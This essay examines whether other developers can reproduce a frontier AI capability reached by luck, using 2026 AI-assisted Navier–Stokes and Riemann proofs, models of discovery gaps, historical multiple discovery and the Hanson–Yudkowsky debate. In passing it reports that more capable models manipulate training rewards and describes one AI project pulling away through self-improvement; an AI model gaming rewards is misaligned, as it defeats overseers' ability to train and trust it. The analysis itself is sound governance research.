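# Whether others can reproduce a frontier AI capability that one developer reached by luck

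## The question, and how a frontier capability comes about

Frontier AI developers are the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable AI systems of their day. Occasionally one of them announces a system that can do something no other system can. Whether and how soon the others can match it matters for AI governance, because developers differ in how much they test a new system before putting it to use. The answer depends partly on how the first developer succeeded. If it succeeded by luck, the capability may be very hard for others to reproduce, or very easy if the luck lay only in finding the method.

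OpenAI made such an announcement on 8 September 2026, when it published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. The proof shows that a fluid at rest, under a smooth force, can reach unbounded speed in a finite time. The question was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute named in 2000. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives OpenAI's account. The company had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September, staff heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the prize problems, and they set groups of AI agents (copies of the model that work independently, run code and message each other) to work on all the open ones. Some groups tried to prove that a fluid's speed always stays bounded, and others tried to disprove it. Nearly 100 agents first settled a related question, about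 the Euler equations for fluids without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents over from the other problems, and a group of about 10,000 found the Navier–Stokes proof 88 hours after the first agents had started.

Nobody outside OpenAI had the model, which the company described as "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra, its strongest public model. The proof came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. But according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen of Cambridge and colleagues found that the Lean code does not match the written paper, though Hansen believes the code contains a valid solution.

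Anyone can now read the proof, so a second developer would have to reproduce the capability behind it. A capability is something an AI system can do at a stated level of reliability, and one proof from one group of agents among many doesn't establish how reliable the system is. Better evidence came on 6 October, when OpenAI released further results from its internal model. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. If each group of results answers one problem, the model solved roughly one in eleven. Nearly every result came from a single agent answering a single prompt. OpenAI chose what to publish, and not every proof has a Lean version yet, but hundreds of results are hard to attribute to a single stroke of luck.

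Then on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, another of the prize problems, which he found by working with the company's model Claude. He used an unreleased research version, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. The proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, and the non-profit that develops Lean declared "full confidence" in it after running the checker, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The two announcements came 73 days apart, but that gap does not measure how long Anthropic took to catch up, because the problems were different and Alpöge worked alongside the model. By his own account, in ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), it "far outpaced" him only near the end. The dates also don't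 show when either company's model first had the ability.

### How a developer makes a frontier model

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that together turn a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without training it, and copying them is easy. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, has 175 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 350 gigabytes, less than many external hard drives hold. A model whose weights anyone may download is called an open-weight model. The methods, data, settings and order of steps used to produce a model are called its recipe. A company may publish the weights without the recipe, and someone who steals only the weights can run that model but doesn't learn how to make the next one.

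Training starts from random weights. In pretraining, software feeds the model text in tokens (short words or parts of words) and, after each batch, slightly adjusts the weights in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. Pretraining uses a great deal of text and most of the training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations in the run, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb is C ≈ 6ND, where C is compute, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and 300 billion training tokens, so the rule gives 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹), or about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. A developer that doubles both the weights and the text needs four times the compute.

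Pretraining produces a model that continues text well, and reinforcement learning then trains it to do tasks. The model attempts a problem many times, a checker scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Generating the attempts, many of which fail, uses compute. The data at this stage are tasks that can be scored reliably, such as writing programs that must pass tests, and someone has to build them. Scoring also takes skill because more capable models are better at manipulating the rewards, according to Business Today.

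Most of the ideas enter earlier, in small experiments. Before a large training run, a developer tries out changes to the design, data mixture and settings on models that cost a tiny fraction as much. Many changes do nothing, and some help a small model but fail in a large one. Researchers therefore test at several sizes and extrapolate using scaling laws, which are regular relations between a model's size, its data and its prediction error. The changes that pass these tests raise algorithmic efficiency, which means the developer needs less compute to reach a fixed level of performance. The scarce input is skilled people, who decide which experiments to spend compute on and notice when a bad result comes from a bug rather than a bad idea. Much of their skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice or from colleagues and which written descriptions do not fully convey.

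Running the finished model takes compute too. In the Navier–Stokes effort, the agents produced about 130 billion tokens on that problem alone, so a university department with a copy of the weights might still have lacked the compute to find the proof.

### What it means to follow

Replication means training a new model to the same design as an existing one and getting nearly the same performance, as Meta tried to do for GPT-3 with OPT-175B. Reproduction means reaching the same capability by any route, including a different design. Reproduction matters more for most safety questions, because the effects of a system that can break into computer networks don't depend on whether its design was copied. The lag is the time between the leader reaching a level of capability and a follower reaching it.

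Followers get a good deal of help from diffusion, the spread of models, methods, data and know-how from one developer to others through papers, open weights, theft, or employees who change jobs. Another channel is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a rival's model so that it learns some of the same abilities. A follower may also reach the capability without any of this help. Historians of science use the term multiple discovery for cases where two or more teams independently find the same idea or result.

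Even the people involved cannot always tell which of these has happened. Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, published closely related results, including one on the Euler equations. They had worked on the problem for almost a year with the help of several AI models, including OpenAI's. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes Buckmaster's complaint that he asked OpenAI whether it had trained its model on their sessions and did not get an answer. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's unpublished work, and points out that the pair's Euler result is for a fluid with an outside force acting on it, while its own involves no such force. It also concedes that it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. On that evidence,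 the episode could be multiple discovery, diffusion through user data, or some of both. Only the rumour's role is beyond dispute, because OpenAI itself reports it.

### Four things people call unrepeatable

People who call a success a fluke, or say that nobody else could have done it, may mean any of four things, and a follower needs something different in each case.

Luck in discovery is chance in finding a recipe that works reliably once it is known. Suppose a team tries forty ways of ordering its training data, with no strong reason to prefer any of them, and the thirty-first produces a model that can do a week's work unaided. Anyone who uses that order afterwards gets the same result. Because chance affected only the search, a follower with a full description needs one trial instead of forty. A follower without one can pay for its own search.

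A hint may be enough to start such a search. Willison asks whether knowing that an unpublished solution exists might now be enough to make others spend millions of dollars to get there first. He compares this with computer security, where someone who hears that a program has an unpatched flaw can set agents to find it. His question is based on one episode, and OpenAI had a new model that it wanted to test anyway. The rumour set off OpenAI's search even though its main point was wrong, since Alpöge and Buckmaster had not solved a prize problem. Chance then helped to steer the search. OpenAI had included the Euler question among a set of "easier" problems, and moved its agents to Navier–Stokes only after they surprised it by solving the Euler question.

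Luck in training is chance in the outcome of a run, so that the same recipe succeeds only some of the time. Two runs with identical data and settings can still differ in their random starting weights and in the order in which the examples arrive, and one may end with a skill that the other lacks. A complete description of the recipe does not spare the follower the failures. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and the first success takes 1/p runs on average. With p at one in five, that is five runs on average, and eleven for a better than 90 percent chance. So the follower needs compute for repeated runs, or else a copy of the weights from the run that worked. The leader would face the same odds if it had to start again. (Chance also plays a part in using a finished model, as when one group of agents finds a proof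 and another does not. A fresh attempt of that sort requires no new training, so it costs far less.)

An idiosyncratic insight is an idea that came from one person's unusual way of thinking, and that more trials of the ordinary kind would probably not have produced. Human mathematicians working on the Navier–Stokes problem provided a good example. For years the dominant approach to such problems was to simulate a fluid on a computer and then prove that the errors were small enough not to matter. Luis Martínez-Zoroa worked without a computer in his 2021 doctoral thesis. He and his adviser, Diego Córdoba, stacked infinitely many well-behaved solutions in layers so that the combination was singular. By 2023 they had made this work for a version of the Euler equations, though with a force too irregular for the prize problem. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium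 Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI and the Alpöge–Buckmaster team both relied heavily on this work.

They could do so because the idea had been published. If a company had kept it as a trade secret, a follower would have needed to hire someone who knew it, wait for a leak, think of it independently, or find a way around it. A good idea can also come by accident, so the line between this case and luck in discovery is blurred. A rough test is whether a follower with a large budget and no special inspiration would have found the idea by trial and error.

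Scarce resources are the most obvious of the four kinds of obstacle. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the computation had cost several million dollars. Willison estimates that the 300 billion tokens the agents produced across all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. Neither figure includes the cost of training the model. A follower can overcome this kind of obstacle with money and chips, or, if it has neither, by waiting for chips to get cheaper and algorithms to become more efficient. Information helps only by reducing the compute needed. Data that only one company holds and people who have managed a very large run are scarce in the same sense.

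In practice the four mix, and one can substitute for another. More compute lets a developer run more experiments, which gives it more chances of a lucky find, and a good insight may eliminate the need for most of that compute. Outsiders can rarely tell how much each contributed. OpenAI, for example, gave the number of messages its agents had sent to the nearest hundred thousand, but disclosed almost nothing about how it had trained the model.

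### Why it matters whether others can follow

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who believe the gap between AI's power and human control over it is widening dangerously fast. Some employees want their companies to stop training new models, according to Business Today, and Anthropic has said it may slow down or hold back releases even at a commercial cost. How much this restraint achieves depends on what others can do in the meantime.

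Easier reproduction helps whichever developer is behind, whether it is careful or reckless. Suppose a careful developer spends an extra three months on testing and safeguards before it uses a capability (its safety delay), a reckless developer spends none, and the lag between the first developer reaching the capability and the second is six months. If the careful developer leads, it finishes its tests three months before the reckless one reaches the capability. If the reckless developer leads, the careful one is ready to use the capability nine months later. Shortening the lag to two months cuts those nine months to five, so a careful follower catches up sooner. But it also means that when the careful developer leads, its reckless rival is using the capability a month before the careful developer's tests are done.

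These calculations assume that followers keep up their pace when the leader stops. Followers that have relied on the leader's papers and model outputs may slow down without new ones. The catch-up time, which is how long the leader could stop and still be ahead, would then be longer than the lag.

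## What independent discovery shows about luck

Sociologists have long argued about whether discoveries depend on particular people. Their main evidence was how often two people or teams independently made the same discovery. The same reasoning applies to a new AI capability. If the first developer needed rare luck to reach it, others will probably take a long time to repeat it. If ordinary effort was enough, another developer should succeed soon. The time between the first success and the second is therefore evidence about luck, though it is easy to misread.

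### The gap between the first team and the second

Suppose n teams are working towards the same capability, and each succeeds at random, at a rate of r per year that doesn't depend on how long it has been trying. After one team succeeds, the other n − 1 have a combined rate of (n − 1)r. The chance that none of them has succeeded t years later is e^(−(n−1)rt), so the expected gap between the first and second success is 1/((n − 1)r) years.

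Suppose five teams are trying to develop the same capability independently, and each discovers it at an average rate of r times per year. If the capability is a lucky find, r might be 0.10, and a team working alone would need ten years on average. If it is within ordinary reach, r might be 0.75, and the average would be 16 months.

| Five teams | r = 0.10 | r = 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected wait for the first success | 2 years | about 3 months |
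| Expected gap before the second | 2.5 years | 4 months |
| Chance of a gap of four months or less | 12% | 63% |
| Chance of a gap of more than a year | 67% | 5% |

A gap of four months or less between the first and second success is about five times as likely if the capability was within ordinary reach as if it was found by luck. Someone who first thought the two explanations equally likely should now put about 83 percent on ordinary reach. This evidence isn't decisive, because a lucky find would still be followed by a gap this short one time in eight. A year without a second success would be stronger evidence, shifting the odds by about 13 to 1 towards luck, provided the other four teams were really trying.

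The gap depends only on (n − 1)r. Forty-one teams at r = 0.01 would produce the same gaps as five teams at r = 0.10, so an observer who doesn't know how many teams tried cannot work out r from the gaps. The expected gap is also the average wait until the first follower succeeds. At r = 0.75, that wait is four months, but any particular follower takes 16 months on average. Sixteen months is the relevant figure for a careful developer that wants to match one reckless leader.

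The gap also does not show whether the luck was in discovery or in training, because both kinds lower r while the recipe stays secret. Their effects differ only once others know the recipe.

### Why the announcement spoils the evidence

The calculation assumes that the other teams' rate stays the same after the first success. In practice, news of a success can speed up rivals' searches or start new ones, as the rumour about the prize problems did at OpenAI. Suppose the capability was a lucky find, with r at 0.10, and the announcement raises every other team's rate to 0.75. The gap then averages four months, the same as if the capability had been within ordinary reach all along, so the 5 to 1 evidence against luck disappears.

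Only work begun before the announcement can separate the two explanations. A team that had already chosen its method and committed its budget did so without knowing that anyone could succeed, so its progress before the announcement shows how fast the work went without that knowledge. Even that team may speed up once it hears the news, so the clearest evidence is a dated log or confidential submission showing that it already had the result. OpenAI began its Navier–Stokes search only after hearing the rumour, so the twelve-hour gap between Alpöge and Buckmaster's publication and OpenAI's is weak evidence of how hard the shared part of the problem was.

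A newly published method or a cheaper generation of chips may also raise every team's rate, r, before anyone has succeeded. The gaps between successes will then be short even if r was close to zero a year earlier. This doesn't undermine the inference in the same way, because the capability did take less luck by the time of the first success.

### How experiments buy chances

A team's rate of discovery depends on how many experiments it can run as well as on how hard the idea is to find. Suppose a useful change to the recipe turns up once in every 1,000 experiments. A team that runs 50 experiments a year will wait 20 years for it on average, and one that runs 5,000 will wait about ten weeks. With five teams, the expected gap between the first success and the second is five years at the slower pace and 18 days at the faster one. Observers would probably call the discovery a fluke in the first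 case and routine in the second, though the idea is the same.

Most recipes need more than one find, and the time it takes to reproduce them depends on whether researchers can recognise each find by itself. If a recipe needs three finds, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance per experiment, and each improves the test scores on its own, a team can keep one while it looks for the next. It then needs about 3,000 experiments, which takes 0.6 years at 5,000 a year. If scores improve only when all three changes are present in the same experiment, the odds are one in a billion per experiment and the average wait is 200,000 years. Running a hundred times as many experiments would still leave an average wait of 2,000 years.

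A developer that has succeeded is therefore very unlikely to have found the right combination by chance. Either its researchers found the parts separately, in which case other teams can too, or they had a reason to try that particular combination, which makes it an insight rather than luck. A change that helps only in a full-sized model is harder to find, because small experiments will not reveal it. If each large run still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the change and a company can afford five a year, it would wait 200 years on average.

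### The lists of multiple discoveries

History gives some idea of how large the combined rate usually is. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that more than one person had made independently. They searched biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901, according to Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*. Five men had claims to the steamboat, and at least six said they had independently applied electricity to the railway. "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" Ogburn and Thomas asked. They concluded that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions are in place and do not depend on any single inventor, according to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?* Critics later attacked the list for being imprecise about what counts as the same idea, according to INSEAD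 Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*.

In a 1961 paper quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, Robert Merton, a sociologist at Columbia University, proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" and that the ones made only once are those that need explaining. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, who left many of his results unpublished. Later scientists made the same discoveries without having seen his work, so the ideas could not have spread from him to them.

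In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) pointed out that discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions, which nobody had identified well. Historians know which scientists made a discovery, but they usually don't know how many others tried and failed. Merton worried that funding bodies trying to avoid wasteful duplication would support too few people on a problem for anyone to solve it. That worry is reasonable under the gap model, where cutting five teams to one at r = 0.10 raises the average wait for the first success from two years to ten.

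He also accounted for genius, arguing that other scientists would eventually have made a genius's discoveries, but that it would have taken a considerable number of them. In the model, a genius corresponds to a team with a far higher success rate than any other. Suppose one team averages 1 success per year and four others average 0.05 each. The exceptional team comes first five times out of six, and the first success takes ten months on average. When the exceptional team wins, it takes another five years on average before one of the other four succeeds. So the first team can have a long lead even when the discovery is inevitable in the long run.

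### Whether the pattern looks like chance

If many people each have a small, independent chance of making a given discovery within some period, the number who make it follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of one discoverer per discovery, 37 percent of the possible discoveries go unmade in that period. Another 37 percent have one discoverer, 18 percent have two, and 8 percent have three or more. A historian would find many discoveries that two or more people made independently, even though more than a third of the possible discoveries were not made at all.

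The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton compared this distribution with the historical lists and concluded that chance was the main cause of the pattern. According to the publisher's description of his 2004 book, he holds that logic, genius and the spirit of the age matter mainly by helping or limiting a process of chance combination. In The Psychologist he argues that multiples are not evidence that society determines what scientists discover. The numbers above partly support him, because a long list of multiples is compatible with many discoveries failing to happen on time.

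More recent work disputes the Poisson fit. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, looked for multiples among 12,564 influential papers published between 1900 and 2020. They chose papers with at least 100 citations and a score above 0.2 on the disruption index, which is

D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ).

Nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the paper in question but none of its references, Nⱼ the number that cite both, and Nₖ the number that cite only the references. A high score means that later researchers cite the paper instead of the work it built on. When several high-scoring papers shared the same most-cited reference, Li and colleagues counted them as multiple discoveries. The group sizes had a long tail, with more large groups than a Poisson distribution would produce. They found the same pattern in Merton's 264 cases, Simonton's 1,434, and 880 from a database of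 protein structures.

A long tail can arise in at least two ways. Some discoveries may attract far more searchers than others, so that a few are close to certain while many depend on one person. Or one success may make others more likely as news of it spreads. We can't tell from the shape of the distribution which explanation is right, and they have opposite implications for luck. If the number of searchers explains the tail, the famous discoveries were within reach of many teams, but if the spread of news explains it, a lucky find could have produced a large group of followers who would never have made the discovery on their own.

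The grouping method also doesn't ensure that discoveries were independent. One of Li and colleagues' examples is the double helix, which Watson and Crick proposed in 1953 and Franklin and Gosling also supported that year. But Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's X-ray data, so this is at least partly a case of diffusion. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, found an error in the other direction. If one of two simultaneous papers cites the other, later papers that cite both lower the citing paper's score on the index. In the extreme case, that single citation moves its score from 1, the maximum, to −1, the minimum. Each of the ten landmark papers on which the index differed most from their own measure was one of several presenting the same breakthrough, sometimes from independent teams and sometimes from the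 same authors. The index may therefore miss some of the multiples that Li and colleagues wanted to count.

Li and colleagues take their result to support Merton's claim that discoveries are inevitable in the right historical context. That seems too strong. Their dataset contains only discoveries that people made, so it can't show how many they missed.

### What happens when researchers count every idea

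The lists have a similar weakness, because their compilers looked for multiples and did not try to count discoveries made only once. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects studies that start from a broad set of papers or patents, and these give much lower rates of multiples.

Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists in 1966. Nearly two thirds said someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, but only 1.2 percent said this had already happened on their current project. Clancy assumes that the average project was half finished, which implies about a 2.5 percent risk of being beaten on any one project.

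Hill and Stein had better data, which came from structural biology. Researchers in that field work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and normally submit each finished model to the Protein Data Bank before publication. Submissions usually stay confidential until then, so Hill and Stein could see when two teams had been working on closely related proteins before either had published. This is close to ideal, because the evidence predates the announcement. Between 1999 and 2017, teams overlapped in this way on 2.9 percent of proteins.

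Painter and colleagues looked for technical words new to evolutionary medicine, which usually meant that someone had borrowed an idea from another field. Of the 3,488 new words that stayed in use, 197 (5.6 percent) first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. Clancy thinks 2 to 3 percent is more plausible, since some of those papers had the same author. Michaël Bikard searched PubMed, a database of 29.3 million biomedical papers, for pairs of papers that other scientists habitually cite side by side, and found 10,927. This count can't be converted into a rate because his method only detects papers that enough others have cited.

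Patents give the lowest estimate of how often people independently invent the same thing. Until 2013 the United States gave patent rights to the first person to invent something, even if someone else filed first, so the patent office had to rule on competing claims. It issued 1,329 such rulings between 1998 and 2014, compared with about 6.3 million successful applications over roughly the same period. Even if every ruling involved independent invention, the rate was only about 0.02 percent. That probably understates how often people have the same idea, because inventors who give up before filing aren't counted.

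Clancy then asks how long it would take someone else to publish an idea if its discoverer had dropped it. If the chance of that is 2 to 3 percent a year, the chance that nobody has done so after 20 years is between 0.97²⁰ and 0.98²⁰, or 54 to 67 percent. If a typical project takes two years, so that the 2 to 3 percent applies to each two-year period, the range rises to 74 to 82 percent. By this estimate, the ideas in most papers would go at least 20 years without anyone else publishing them.

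This annual chance is close to (n − 1)r in the gap model. At 2.5 percent, the expected gap would be 40 years. Even the lucky find in the five-team example had a combined rate of 0.4 per year, which is 16 times as high. So a discovery can be very difficult by the standards of the people competing to make it and still be much easier to repeat than an average scientific paper.

Clancy cautions that the yearly chance behind his estimate may rise or fall as a field develops, and surely differs between ideas. People also stop looking for something once they know it exists, so his estimate misses rediscoveries that would otherwise have happened. Lück and colleagues studied what happened when the US patent office began disclosing applications after 18 months instead of waiting until it granted them. Earlier disclosure led to 5 to 15 percent fewer later applications that overlapped with pending ones.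 Evidently some people do reinvent things when they don't know those things already exist, but this doesn't show that most people would.

### Important ideas have more people looking for them

The estimate of 2 to 3 percent a year is for an idea picked at random, and most papers and patents have little impact. Ideas that people expect to matter attract far more attempts. Hill and Stein tested this by predicting how many citations a protein's structure would bring, using only facts available before anyone started work, such as whether humans have the protein. More teams worked on the proteins with higher predicted citations. The most popular set of similar proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median set. Papers on proteins that more than one team had solved received 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for the rest.

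Hagstrom's survey and the patent records both suggest that important ideas are more likely to be discovered independently. Scientists whose work was cited more were more likely to report that someone had beaten them to a result, and patent examiners rejected later applications for duplicating valuable patents more often than for duplicating minor ones. If an important idea has a 10 percent chance of a second discovery each year, the probability that nobody makes it within 20 years is 12 percent. Clancy concludes that the main body of scientific and technical knowledge is fairly robust to chance, but that more minor ideas are not. He thinks the fragile ideas are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people were looking for them.

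In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Potter (2025) took about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970, drawn from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions, and checked whether anyone else had made a plausible attempt at each. For 105 of them (55 percent), someone else had at least described a workable version or made a serious effort to build one. For 72 (38 percent), more than one inventor had succeeded or come close. The proportion with any such attempt varied little over the period or between electrical, chemical, mechanical and medical inventions.

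Potter tried to leave out copying. He excluded Thomas Hancock's process for vulcanising rubber, for instance, because Hancock apparently started by studying a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber. He counted Julius Lilienfeld's 1926 patent for something like a transistor, although Lilienfeld almost certainly could not have built one with the materials of the time. Potter acknowledges that many cases were judgement calls and that he generally trusted historians who said that two efforts were independent. The 38 percent figure is more useful here, since an idea on paper still needs a lot of work to become a working device.

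Even a high rate of multiple discovery does not rule out that many possible discoveries were missed. In the Poisson example with an average of one discoverer, 42 percent of the discoveries that happen have more than one discoverer, which is close to Potter's figure, but 37 percent of possible discoveries don't happen in the period. The true share of missed inventions could be quite different if some attract many more inventors than others.

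Potter offers some evidence against Clancy's worry about ideas that look unimportant at first. His sample includes inventions that people valued at the time, such as the miner's safety lamp, and others they appreciated only later, such as electrical induction, and the overall rate of multiples is still high. He calls this evidence weak because he didn't compare the rates for the two groups.

In AI, many developers may seek the same capability even if only one would try the method that produces it. Every frontier developer already knows that a system able to do a week's work unaided would be valuable, so many people are trying to build one. But the change to the training data that makes it work may look so unpromising that only one team ever tests it. If no other change would work, other developers may fail to reproduce the capability for years. If other changes would work as well, their chances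 depend on how many people want the capability, and the evidence on important inventions is the better guide.

### How long inventions waited

Another way to look for luck is to measure how long an invention took to appear once it had become possible. In the gap model, this wait averages 1/(nr) years, and no announcement can shorten it because nobody has succeeded yet. Potter later used Anthropic's model Claude to estimate the wait for 166 of the major inventions, as excerpted in (Roughly) Daily's *Great inventions are never, and great discoveries are seldom, the work of any one mind*. More than half appeared within ten years of becoming straightforward to make. Of the 60 made after 1900, 75 percent did.

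Thirty inventions were exceptions, appearing more than a century after Claude's estimate of when they had become possible. All but one dated from before 1900. Many early versions weren't practical or weren't needed yet, but Potter thinks the safety pin may have been useful much sooner and that nobody happened to think of it. He makes clear that the estimated dates are an AI system's guesses. The sample also leaves out anything that people could have invented by 1970 but didn't. Still, the trend towards shorter waits is what the model predicts as more people run more experiments.

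### Science on two sides of a border

News of a discovery changes what everyone else does, which complicates all this evidence. Political conflict has occasionally cut scientific communities off from each other for years, which allows a more direct test. If most discoveries were within easy reach, both sides should have kept making the same ones.

On his website, The Technium, Kevin Kelly argues that in ancient times, when little or no news crossed between continents, each continent developed its technologies in much the same order. That would be evidence against luck in the broad course of technology, but it has little bearing on gaps of a few months or years, because two peoples can develop the same tools in the same order centuries apart.

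The First World War separated scientists for a shorter time and left better records. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, whose study Clancy describes, found that journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and that conferences between the two sides largely stopped. The share of citations to papers from the other side fell by 85 percent. They also translated the titles of scientific papers into English and compared them. Before 1914, American titles were about as similar to titles from Germany and its allies as to other American titles. During the war, the similarity to titles from the other side fell each year. It stopped falling when the journals began to arrive again, but it did not fully recover.

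The topics the two communities wrote about diverged quickly when they could no longer read each other's work. The study doesn't measure whether they reached the same results, and the war must have changed what many of them worked on. Part of the divergence may therefore reflect different priorities rather than an inability to make the same discoveries.

The Cold War lasted much longer. Borjas and Doran, whom Clancy also discusses, studied American mathematics before and after the Soviet Union collapsed. In Moscow, Andrei Kolmogorov had built a school that attracted some of the best young Soviet mathematicians over four decades. One of them, Vladimir Arnold, solved the thirteenth of the problems David Hilbert set in 1900 and started a new field called symplectic topology. American mathematicians did much less in these areas than their numbers would suggest. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician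 at Harvard, said in 1990 that he had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When he asked a Soviet colleague, he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

That is hard to reconcile with the idea that somebody else always finds the answer within a few years. Diaconis knew his problem was worth solving, and he had a large and capable community to ask. However, American mathematics as a whole does not seem to have been transformed when the Soviet results arrived. The total number of papers and the citations to them changed little. Perhaps the most important results had already reached the United States, or American mathematicians had found them independently.

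Clancy suggests taking the 100 most cited Soviet papers that stayed inside the country and counting how many had a counterpart in the West. A high count would support the view that important results are discovered more than once even when ideas don't spread. It would still be an imperfect guide to AI, because the leader's rivals can hire its staff and use its products, so they are far less isolated from it than American mathematicians were from Soviet ones.

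## Whether AI has advanced by a few large insights or many small ones

How much rivals need a leader's discoveries depends partly on how much a single discovery is worth. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that every frontier company regularly finds changes that let it reach the same performance with less compute (quoted by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, 2026). Most cut the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2, some by about 2, and occasionally one by about 10. A rival can make up for lacking a 1.2× improvement by buying 20 percent more compute, but making up for a 10× improvement takes ten times the compute, which it may be unable to buy.

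Small finds also tend to average out. Suppose several teams work in secret, finds arrive at random, and the average team becomes 100 times as efficient over some years. If each find multiplies efficiency by 10, the average team makes two. About one team in seven makes at least four, and so becomes at least 100 times as efficient as the average team. If each find multiplies efficiency by 1.2, the average team makes about 25, and the chance of getting that far ahead is below one in 100,000. A team with five more finds than average, which is fairly ordinary luck, would be only 2.5 times as efficient as the average team.

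### Hanson and Yudkowsky

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this between 2008 and 2013. Yudkowsky thought that one AI project might pull away from the rest of the world within weeks or even hours, by finding better algorithms and using the improved system to find more. Hanson expected many teams to advance together.

Hanson's main argument is that most of the value of innovation, in software as elsewhere, comes from many small improvements. A single secret idea can sometimes put a firm ahead in one product, but it makes little difference to a nation's total output, which depends on thousands of products. Hanson thinks an AI that could do almost any mental work would resemble a nation in this way. A program that only plays Go is more like a single product, so we can learn little about general AI from a small team's sudden success at Go.

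Hanson later proposed a test using citations. If you divide each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, the distribution looks nearly the same in most disciplines. He reasoned that a field with unusually large breakthroughs should have an unusually unequal distribution, and predicted that machine learning would not have one. But he noted that researchers may cite the best paper in their field heavily whether it is slightly better than the next one or a hundred times better. Citations would then reflect only the ranking of advances, and the test would miss large ones. Hanson thought this unlikely, but it seems to me a serious problem.

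More direct evidence comes from older areas of computing. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) quotes Katja Grace's 2013 review of chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. She found that improvements tended to be incremental and to form a fairly smooth curve over the years. She warned that her sample probably favoured problems on which progress was fast and easy to measure.

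A capability can appear suddenly even if every improvement behind it is small. None of the many advances that led to the first atomic bomb produced any explosive yield alone, but together they produced the equivalent of about 22,000 tonnes of TNT. However, a rival that had made most of the same small advances would also have been close to a bomb.

Yudkowsky based his case on what better algorithms might do. A human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and he thought most of the difference in ability came from how the brain works. He guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as intelligent as a person's. In 2017 he pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that played Go better than its predecessors without using anything people had learned about the game. Hanson replied that one large advance should not much change estimates of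 how common large advances are, though two in a row would be stronger evidence.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reviews the predictions in the debate and concludes that Hanson probably did a little better. Hanson had expected AI designs to converge on a standard, which would make it easier for one project to use another's improvements. Yudkowsky had expected most improvements to stay within the project that made them. Designs did converge, and an improvement to the standard one now helps with text, speech and images. Hanson also wrote that "AI successes come when hardware costs fall enough to implement old methods more vigorously", which describes the following decade well. Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, a database of hand-written facts that Hanson thought promising, and probably right that AI would arrive before anyone could copy a human brain into a computer.

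### Which innovations made models more efficient

One study estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given performance fell by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. A later paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), tries to break that reduction down by innovation.

They first trained small models and changed one component at a time, measuring how much compute each version needed to reach the same prediction error. They tested the mathematical functions between layers, the way the model represents word order, the steps that keep its internal numbers in range, the rule for adjusting the weights, and the schedule for how large those adjustments are. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than 2×, and the choice among common schedules made almost no difference. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the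 separate gains predicted a 21.7× reduction from the older baseline design, but all the changes together gave only 7.9×.

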